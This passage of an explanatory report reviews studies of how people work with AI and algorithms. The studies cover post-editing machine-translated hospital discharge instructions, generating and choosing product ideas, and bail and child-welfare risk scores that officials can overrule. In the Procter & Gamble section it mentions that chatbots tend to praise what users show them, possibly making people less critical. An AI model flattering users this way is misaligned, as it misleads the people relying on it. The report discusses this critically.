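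Faster translation would not by itself get instructions to families before they leave. The recorded times exclude preparation and time in the queue. If a translation takes three days to arrive and an hour to write, saving half an hour barely changes the wait. A hospital would also need an editor available whenever doctors discharge patients, including evenings and weekends.

Otherwise, staff have to choose between an unreviewed draft and no translation. The HHS letter's exception covers emergencies, such as an ambulance crew treating a patient. The National Law Review calls the exception narrow, so it probably does not cover an ordinary discharge when the translator has gone home.

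The better choice for the patient depends on the language. An unreviewed Spanish draft with a clear warning, followed by a corrected version the next day, would probably help a family more than a page in English. A Somali draft of the quality found in Seattle could easily do more harm than an interpreter's spoken explanation alone. Martos and colleagues also caution against assuming how families would weigh quality against speed, since nobody asked them in either study.

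Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation may be acceptable for low-risk text such as appointment scheduling, but only in languages where the program meets strict standards. The federal rule sorts text by content, and their proposal would also sort it by language. A practical argument for the simpler federal rule is that a hospital may serve speakers of dozens of languages, and testing the program properly in each one takes trained bilingual scorers. The tests also have to be repeated when the supplier changes the model.

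A hospital can still use such tests without changing the rule. It could have editors correct drafts in Spanish and Bengali, and have translators start from scratch in languages where the drafts are so poor that editing saves little time or leaves too many errors.

### Newer systems and the translation contests

ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better in Somali or Armenian. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main public test of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 60 systems, 24 of which were large language models and popular online services. The test covered 30 language pairs, half of them with human evaluation, and used difficult texts because older test sets had become too easy.

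For most of the language pairs with human evaluation, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation. They marked each error in a translation, rated how serious it was, and then scored the text as a whole. They saw whole documents, so they could notice, for example, if a system translated the same term in two different ways.

A good result at WMT is weak evidence that a hospital can drop its reviewer. The contest ranks systems on general text, and a system with a high average score can still make a rare error that would hurt a patient. The contest also leaves out some of the languages in the two hospital studies. The general task at WMT26 (2026) includes translation from English into simplified Chinese, Egyptian Arabic and Eastern Armenian, but not into Spanish, Somali, Vietnamese or Bengali.

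The organisers of WMT26, a machine translation conference in Budapest in November 2026, have decided not to publish preliminary rankings from automatic scores. They encourage the translators who write the reference versions to post-edit machine output, and many language pairs will have no human reference. Claims that a machine "matches human translation" will then need more explanation, because the human version may have started as a machine draft.

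### The work of a post-editor

A post-editor reads the English and the draft, then decides whether to keep, repair or retranslate each sentence. Retranslating is sometimes quicker than repairing a sentence whose structure is wrong. The editor also has to avoid trusting a draft just because it sounds right, since changes in meaning are hard to notice in fluent text.

Besides comparing the translation with the original, a reviewer has to judge whether patients will understand it. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* includes professional translators' comments on the output of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. In Brazilian Portuguese, Google Translate left "PCP", the American abbreviation for a primary care provider, in English, and the other two translated it in a way that would not be widely understood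 in Brazil. Google Translate also converted the English abbreviation for a medical condition into the Portuguese one, which patients would not recognise either.

The translators objected to ChatGPT-4's translation of a medicine's name for a different reason. The patient would be collecting the medicine from an American pharmacy and needed the English name to identify it. Because the translators considered how the patient would use the page, they noticed a problem that a reviewer checking only whether the Portuguese was correct could have missed.

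Software developers have tried to make post-editing easier by highlighting the words most likely to be wrong, as estimated by a second program or from the translation program's own uncertainty. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues tested this with professional post-editors working from English into Italian and Dutch. Some saw highlights from software, some saw highlights derived from human corrections, and some saw none.

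The highlights did not reliably make the editors faster or better. Their effect varied with the type of text, the language and how fast the editor normally worked. Highlights from people did only modestly better than those from software, so more accurate error detection alone would probably not solve the problem.

This is partly because editors who are responsible for the whole text have to read every sentence anyway, so highlighting saves them little reading. It can also slow them down, because they have to consider each marked word even when it is right. If they respond by reading the unmarked text less carefully, they will miss the errors that the software missed. Highlighting also can't mark an omission, because the missing words aren't in the translation. In the yellow-zone instruction, every word in the translation was correct, but it left out medicines that were in the English.

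A hospital might benefit more from software that marks passages in the English that seem to be missing from the translation. The editor would still need to read everything, but would have a better chance of noticing omissions, which are the hardest errors to see in the draft. A trial should measure how many planted omissions editors find with and without the marks, and how many correct sentences they change needlessly.

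### Literary translation

Discharge instructions suit post-editing because the translation needs to preserve the meaning and be easy to follow. A plain, literal sentence is usually good enough and often best. In fiction, an accurate sentence can still fail, for example by losing a joke or a character's way of speaking.

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, compared three ways of translating a Kurt Vonnegut short story from English into Catalan and Dutch: machine translation, post-editing (a person correcting the machine's draft), and unaided human translation. They defined creativity as a combination of novelty and acceptability, so an unusual solution counted only if it also worked in the new language. Reviewers rated the unaided translations most creative, followed by the post-edited versions and then the machine translations.

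The story's title, "2BR02B", is a telephone number that an English speaker can read aloud as "to be or naught to be", a play on Hamlet's line. A machine can copy the characters exactly but lose the joke. A translator might look for another number that sounds like the line in Dutch or Catalan, rewrite the title, or move the joke elsewhere in the story. Each choice changes the words to keep their effect, which the federal definition of a qualified medical translator would not allow.

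The post-editors were also translators and could have made the same choices. But a post-editor starts by looking for mistakes in the draft, and a literal sentence without any gives them little reason to change it. Someone who starts from the English sentence has to consider how to phrase the translation. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral concluded that working from the machine's draft constrained the translators' creativity.

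Their translation system was older than today's large language models, which might give editors better material because they can offer several versions of a sentence and imitate a style on request. A publisher could test this by having some translators write their own version before seeing the machine's suggestions, as the doctors in one of the chatbot trials did with their diagnoses. This would use up much of the time that post-editing saves.

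## Product design and the split between proposing and choosing

Design often has no standard for checking a decision, whereas a doctor's diagnosis can turn out right or wrong and a reviewer can compare a translation with the English original. A company that wants a toothbrush for people with arthritis could sell one with a thick handle, a hand strap or a large electric switch, and any of them might succeed. Without a right answer, researchers cannot count the errors a person catches, so they rely on judges' ratings or the product's later sales.

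Design work is also easier to divide, because one party can propose options and another can choose among them. A poor proposal does little harm if somebody discards it. The result depends on how good the chosen option is, so a company needs good proposals, enough variety among them, and someone who can recognise the best one. AI can improve one of these three while making another worse.

### Proposing new products at Procter & Gamble

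*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as how to get people to try an unfamiliar type of product. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development.

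Each person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one, and developed it into a proposal of one or two pages. Nineteen business and engineering students and recent graduates then rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Each proposal received about three ratings.

| Arrangement | Proposals | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share rated in the top 10% |
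|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal past about 14% of the others. One person with GPT-4 did at least as well as two people without it. The benefit to pairs is less certain, because pairs with AI beat pairs without it by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance. Their lead in top-rated proposals could also be chance.

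People with AI also wrote much longer proposals, averaging nearly 900 words compared with about 380 for people working alone without AI, and the judges may have rewarded the extra detail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and ratings among the proposals written without AI, but those were mostly far shorter. Better evidence is that the five initial ideas, before anyone had written them up, were also better with AI. The judges were neither customers nor managers at the company, and some were much harsher than others; their average scores ranged from 4.1 to 7.0. The experiment did not follow any product to market.

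AI did not help people choose. In the June 2026 journal version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for picking at random. Chatbots tend to praise what users show them, which may have made people less critical. People may also understand an idea less well if they did not come up with it themselves. Participants with AI may not have used it to choose.

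An example shows why they still ended up with better proposals. Suppose five ideas deserve scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Someone who picks the best one half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, gets 6.75 on average. If that person picks the best one only 37% of the time, the average falls to about 6.4. An AI that raises every idea's score by half a point more than makes up for this, bringing the average to 6.9. If the person still picked the best idea half the time, the average would be 7.25. A company might get closer to that by having people who did not write the ideas choose among them, but the experiment did not test this.

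### GPT-4 and a crowd of human solvers

At Procter & Gamble, a professional wrote every proposal, with or without help. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) instead compared ideas from a human crowd with ideas that GPT-4 wrote under the researchers' guidance. The ideas were for businesses in a circular economy, where companies reuse materials rather than throw them away.

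Business Data Solutions' *Boussioux, Lane, Zhang, Jacimovic & Lakhani — The Crowdless Future?* (2026) summarises a study in which an open contest in 2023 drew 125 people, who produced 54 solutions. The researchers produced 180 more with GPT-4, half in separate sessions and half in one continuing session, where they asked for each new idea to differ from the earlier ones. They then recruited 300 people online, each of whom rated 13 of the 234 solutions.

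The human solutions were the most novel, with an average rating of 3.51, compared with 3.47 for GPT-4's solutions in the continuing session and 3.23 in the separate sessions. The human crowd also produced more of the highly novel ideas. But the judges rated the human-guided AI solutions higher for financial and environmental value and for overall quality.

A company that wants a workable plan might therefore prefer the AI's proposals, while one looking for something unusual might still pay for a contest. The gap in novelty was small once the researchers asked GPT-4 not to repeat itself, so the prompt matters. The value ratings are also less reliable than they look, because the judges assessed written plans, not businesses. La Nación's *El origen de los malos resultados con IA*, a column on a working paper about AI and innovation, points out that people evaluating ideas can mistake fluent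 writing for quality.

### When the proposals look alike

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI-assisted proposals at Procter & Gamble were more similar in meaning to one another than unassisted ones were. Judges still rated the AI-assisted proposals as more novel, and the gap between the best and worst ideas in each set of five stayed about the same. A judge who reads one proposal at a time can find it novel without knowing that many colleagues have suggested much the same thing.

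In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser report a similar effect in fiction. They gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI ideas.

Having many options helps the person choosing because the options differ. Suppose a manager receives ten independent ideas and can always recognise the best. On average, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average idea. If half of the variation in quality comes from something all ten share, such as the same basic concept, the best will be only about 1.1 standard deviations above average. The manager would then be reading ten documents for roughly the benefit of four or five independent ideas.

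Proposals that share a concept are also more likely to fail together. If all ten assume that customers will use a phone app to reorder toothpaste, and customers won't, the project will fail whichever one is chosen. Rival companies that use similar models may make the same assumption. La Nación explains that language models tend towards typical answers, and that people who have read one find it harder to think of the unusual ideas they might have had alone.

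Asking several models may not solve the problem if they were trained on similar data. *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) describes engineering students who gave the same design brief to Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude and then reviewed the responses as a group. Comparing responses could expose an error that only one model makes, but it is less likely to expose an assumption that all four share.

People can also write down their own ideas before they see the AI's. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* covers a 2026 working paper by Moran Lazar and colleagues, who asked 403 employees of the clothing company H&M for ideas on using shop space more sustainably. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o throughout, only at the start, or only after working alone.

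Employees felt more ownership of an idea when they had spent some of the time working independently, especially if they had produced the first version. Those who felt more ownership were also more willing to promote the idea inside the company. This could matter because ideas in a large firm rarely advance unless someone argues for them. But the researchers measured what employees said just after a half-hour exercise, not what they did later. The reported results also don't show whether starting alone led to more varied ideas.

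### Screening proposals with an AI's recommendation

When proposals are easy to produce, the people who choose among them have more work. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help with choosing. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from its wider community decided which of 48 real entries on health equity were good enough to go to the next round.

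Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and with the same recommendation plus written reasons. The criteria included factual ones, which evaluators could check in the application, and subjective ones.

Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had AI assistance. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, adding written reasons made no clear difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators.

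*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time when they could see its recommendation, while the decisions of people without AI matched it 54% of the time. This large difference does not show whether the evaluators judged better or worse, because agreement rises whether people accept more good advice or more bad advice.

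Suppose GPT-4 were right about 70 of 100 entries. Two groups of evaluators could each agree with it 75 times and get very different results:

| Out of 100 entries | Careful group | Careless group |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 63 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 75 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 55 |

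To tell these groups apart, the researchers used the judgement of four human experts, rather than the AI's, as the standard. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and reported that evaluators did better with either form of AI than without it, but that adding written reasons to a recommendation brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the study, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators who saw reasons also rejected many more entries that the experts would have passed.

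The written reasons lowered the catch rate, in the sense used for the mole example, but in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 helped radiologists. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, but an evaluator who reads that a project "lacks originality" has little to check the claim against. Lane and colleagues also found that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual objections were more likely to override them. These evaluators may have checked more carefully, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support.

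The expert panel is an imperfect standard because experts can reject an unconventional idea that would have worked, and an AI that shares their taste would still look accurate. As with the moles, the two errors have different consequences, since a weak entry that passes still faces another round, while a good entry that is rejected is out of the contest. The organizers could therefore have a second evaluator, who has not seen the AI's reasons, confirm each rejection.

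### Forecasting which ventures raise money

Some choices between new products eventually have a measurable result. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) reports on a working paper by Felipe Csaszar and colleagues that used 30 technology ventures on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for products in advance. Language models and people predicted which of two ventures would raise more money. Each venture launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcome.

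Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put nearly four in five pairs in the right order. The best of the human forecasters, who were 346 experienced managers and three investors with business degrees, got about three in five right. When the researchers combined human and AI predictions, the results were less accurate than the AI's predictions alone. Csaszar attributes this to noise from people's inconsistent judgements.

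This result is a reason not to assume that a human vote improves a forecast. But a combined forecast that gives all the weight to its best member will always match that member, so the loss depends on how the researchers weighted people's predictions. They also did not test letting a person see the AI's forecast and override it only for a good reason. The sample was only thirty ventures, and money raised on Kickstarter measures how many people want to buy a product from its description, not whether the product works or whether buyers like it.

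### Chip floorplanning at Google

In computer chip design, software can score its own proposals. A chip's floorplan sets where its larger components go, including blocks of memory called macros. Poor positions lengthen the wires between components, which can slow the chip and waste power. There are far too many possible layouts to try them all.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error. It places the macros one at a time, and another program then positions the much smaller logic cells. The system receives a score for the finished layout:

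score = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. Over many attempts, the system learns to make placements that lead to higher scores. It can also learn from earlier chips before starting a new one, which the researchers call pre-training.

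Engineers still decide what the chip has to do, which components it needs, how large it can be, and how to weigh the parts of the score. The score is a quick estimate, because calculating a layout's real speed and power use takes much longer. Engineers therefore run the finished layout through standard design tools and decide whether to use it. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that their method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, and Google used it for its own AI chips.

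Other chip researchers disputed the results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released. In their tests, an older technique called simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, often did better. Igor Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, argued that the original paper withheld data that outsiders needed and that its comparisons with other methods were inadequate.

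Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had skipped the pre-training, used much less computing power and stopped training too early. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it after the criticism and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum. Google has kept using the method in later generations of its chips.

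Google's continued use of the system is good evidence that its engineers find it helpful, but outsiders cannot compare rival methods on Google's confidential designs. The dispute arose despite a numerical objective because the two sides disagreed about which chips to test, how much computing to allow and what to compare the system with. People had to settle those questions before they could use any score to judge which method was better.

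### What designers contribute

Someone also has to decide which problem is worth solving. At Procter & Gamble, senior managers chose the problems for every group, and in the circular economy study the organisers set the challenge, so neither experiment could measure what a person adds by defining the problem. A designer might notice that people with arthritis have more trouble opening the toothpaste than holding the brush, which no new brush design would fix. It is plausible that human designers add value this way, but a test would have to let people and AI each define the problem and then compare the resulting products.

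Two experiments have tested taste more directly, with mixed results. At Procter & Gamble, pairs without AI were better at picking their own best idea, but in the other experiment Gemini predicted Kickstarter funding better than managers did. Neither experiment was meant to study professional designers, and picking ideas that a panel will like or buyers will fund is only part of taste. A designer who gives a company a recognisable style may choose something that scores badly at first, and ratings collected in a single day would count that as a mistake. The pooled analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI combined better on creative tasks than on decisions, but it doesn't settle who should make this kind of choice.

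Knowledge of users is harder to separate from general experience. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that, compared with working alone, having AI helped employees who rarely worked on new products about as much as having a partner but no AI helped more experienced staff. GPT-4 apparently made up for some unfamiliarity with the task. But everyone in the experiment already knew the company's products and customers, so it did not show how well AI does without that knowledge. Some companies now ask a chatbot to play the customer, which is quicker than finding real ones. La Nación warns that these simulated customers may treat a higher price as a sign of quality and choose more rationally than real people. A designer who watches someone with stiff fingers struggle with a cap collects evidence that the model may not have.

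At Procter & Gamble, judges' feasibility ratings did not differ significantly between proposals written with and without AI. This is weak evidence that the AI's ideas are as practical as people's, because professionals had edited the AI's ideas and the judges saw only a written plan. An engineer who builds a prototype can discover that a handle cracks when wet or that a factory cannot mould it at an acceptable price. To compare feasibility properly, a company would have to build a sample of human and AI designs, including some that its engineers would have rejected on paper.

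## Bail and child protection decisions with a risk score officials can overrule

A bail decision is easier to check than a product design, because we can see whether a person released before trial returns to court and stays out of trouble. But when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether to release the person on a promise to return, require cash bail (money the person must deposit with the court before going free), or order jail. Many courts advise the judge with a risk score based mostly on the person's criminal record. Some child protection agencies use similar scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

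### What a pretrial risk score predicts

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and it does not use race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it flags some people as a risk for violent crime. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning these scores into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The formulas are set to suit local resources and tolerance for risk, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different places.

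The judge has to weigh more than the score covers. Jail is expensive for the public, and a few days of it can cost a person their job. The judge also needs to know whether bail would change anything. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide arrested people into four groups by what they would do under each decision:

| If released without bail | If given cash bail | Effect of bail |
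|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | No new arrest | None |
| New arrest | No new arrest | Prevents a crime |
| No new arrest | New arrest | Makes things worse |
| New arrest | New arrest | None |

A risk score estimates only the chance that a person would be arrested again if released without bail. It cannot separate people whose crimes bail would prevent from those who would be arrested again regardless. Imai and colleagues propose a different kind of score that would take into account what a person would do both with and without bail, but they have not built one.

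### Missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 105 of those 700 miss court or commit a new crime. A program would have released 50 of the 300 people the judge jailed, and jailed 50 of those the judge released. The records show how the second 50 behaved after release, but not how the first 50 would have behaved, because they were in jail.

If researchers assume that the jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, the program may look safer than it is. A judge may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as threats they made in court.

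Estimates of how many judges do worse than an algorithm depend heavily on how jailed people would have behaved if released, which is unknown. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) first assumed that none of the jailed people in their data would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

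One solution relies on courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 people and strict judges release 80. A researcher can have the program choose 10 of the lenient judges' 90 whom it would have jailed, which leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judges. The records show how all 80 behaved, because the lenient judges released them. If fewer of them misbehaved than of the 80 the strict judges released, the program chose better than the strict judges did.

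### Kleinberg's predicted gains

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used comparisons of this kind to estimate what a machine-learning program could achieve. The study appeared in a journal in 2018 and made the case for algorithms in bail widely known. According to Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*, a court could jail 40% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing the disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

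Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treat noise as useful information. In a more recent paper, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

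The 40% figure came from a simulation in which the program's decisions took effect. In real courts, judges received the scores but could ignore them, and the effects were much smaller. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which risk scores either had no effect on jail rates or reduced them far less than reformers had hoped. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

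### Judges who overrule the score

If judges often ignore the score, its effect depends on how good their reasons are. Angelova and colleagues tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to introduce a pretrial score. Judges there receive a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime.

A judge can overrule a recommendation for two reasons. She may want to release more or fewer people overall, or she may disagree about who is risky. Only the second is a matter of predictive skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

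effect of overruling = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the same number of people with the lowest scores had gone free

A positive result means the judge's choices led to more misconduct. Because the number of releases is the same on both sides, it also means she jailed more people who would have behaved well.

The second rate includes people the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it from differences between judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of people with a score of 4 or below see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 13%, extending the trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of about 14%.

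On average, overruling the algorithm raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overruling recommendations at random. About 10% beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

A court could not easily have picked out this 10% of judges in advance. They had similar political affiliations and years of experience to the other judges, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar kinds of defendants. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

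The judges differed more in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The report to the judge also describes the charges, the person's address, race and gender, and any special concerns a pretrial officer has noted. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to the officer's concerns, which predict more. They were also more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

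The better judges set cash bail less often and required counselling or addiction treatment more often. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a person's finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could train judges to focus on the factors that help, for example by considering what a person can afford before setting bail.

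The method assumes that judges care only about misconduct. A judge who releases a riskier defendant because the defendant is the only carer for a sick parent would look like a poor forecaster. The law in this city limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. But some of the apparent mistakes could still reflect other goals.

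### The Dane County trial

Showing a judge the score in some cases and hiding it in others tests more directly whether it helps. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the study as the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release without a deposit.

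Random assignment partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. The groups with and without the score should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge with the score gives signature bonds to 10 more of these people than the judge without it, 10 fewer of them get unnecessary bail. The difference between the groups is known even though nobody can identify those 10 people.

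The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for that comparison. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set bail. These made up 9.4% of cases in the group without the score and 7.4% in the group with it.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Score's recommendation alone |
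|---|---|---|---|
| Share given cash bail | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| Agreement with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | – |
| Unnecessary bail | – | No clear change | More than the judge |
| New arrests among people given signature bonds | – | No clear change | No clear difference from the judge |

Seeing the risk score made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail and, for non-white people, more errors overall.

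Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the judge alone was clearly preferable if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was then arrested again. Below that ratio, neither was clearly preferable. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports a lower threshold for violent crime, 0.35. The score alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

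Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's nine inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model that newer models have since overtaken. It too was harsher than the judge, and it made more errors overall. The prompt contained only those inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would do with the full case file.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. In Dane County, the recommendation was for bail in 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%, so following the recommendation would probably have led to more unnecessary bail even if the score ranked people as well as the judge did. The county could have narrowed this gap by changing its formula. The trial is therefore evidence against that formula's recommendations, but weaker evidence that the judge predicted behaviour better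 than the score.

The evidence also comes from a single judge, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). If nine in ten judges do worse than an algorithm and one in ten does better, a trial with one judge cannot show what would happen in a whole court. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their results an illustration of the method because the data are interim.

### The same score with harsher judges in Utah

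Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Here the judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about 65% of cases, but judges allowed it in only 18% of cases when they didn't see the score and about 24% when they did.

The Utah judges had less information. They decided from paper files without a hearing, so neither the arrested person nor a lawyer could speak. The judges saw the score, the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and any criminal records they chose to look up.

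Raw figures suggest that the judges picked up on some risk that the score missed. Among people recommended for release in the group without the score, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. But bail may have changed what people did, so this comparison can't show whether the judges were right. About 86% of the people given bail against the recommendation had no new arrest in those two years, although some spent part of that time in jail.

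### Blame and the harsh option

McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that missing outcomes may also push officials towards harshness, because nobody can see the mistake when an official is too harsh. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone they released has committed a murder, but will probably never know if they jailed someone needlessly.

A recommendation can reduce this pressure. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, probably because judges who follow official advice can expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

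Pressure from voters can make judges overrule the score less often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk people just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance brought little visible benefit. A court that tracked only how often judges overruled the score would still have recorded an improvement.

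### Wrong scores at the Allegheny County hotline

The best evidence for letting officials overrule a risk score comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

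The county later discovered that database errors had filled in some inputs as zero. Many displayed scores were slightly wrong and a few were far off. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real reports of child abuse, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could study these by calculating the correct scores and comparing them with what the screeners had done up to December 2017.

The screeners noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The agency opened a case for the family in more than half of the investigations in this range where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations. The screeners investigated reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label about equally often whatever the displayed score,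 even when it was more than 12 points too low.

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those labelled "mandatory" by mistake, so they overruled 43% of the mistaken labels and close to a third of the correct ones. If the recalculated label were always right, at least 40% of the "mandatory" labels would have to be mistaken for most of these overrides to be right. That would be a very high error rate, given that the displayed scores were mostly close to the correct ones.

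This standard is too strict, because the county did not expect screeners to follow every score. A child's record can point to high risk even when a particular call is trivial, or when another worker investigated the same complaint last week. So the study is good evidence that people can catch serious underestimates of risk, but much weaker evidence that their other overrides were right.

The tool itself also seems to have helped. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had the tool, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. The share of investigations that ended without services for the family fell from 63% to 56%. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes could have contributed.

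### Racial disparities

A score can widen racial disparities if its inputs reflect past discrimination or if officials follow it more readily for one group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an example of such uneven use from Kentucky, where the racial gap in jail rates grew after courts introduced a score. Judges followed it more closely in whiter counties, and they overruled low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

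At the hotline, by contrast, screeners investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children after the tool was introduced. Later research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers' overrides may reduce racial disparities, compared with following the score in every case.

But a smaller gap does not show that the agency investigated the right families. If screeners closed some reports about Black children who were in danger, the gap would shrink but those children would be worse off. Screeners may instead have spared families that had done nothing wrong a frightening and intrusive investigation.

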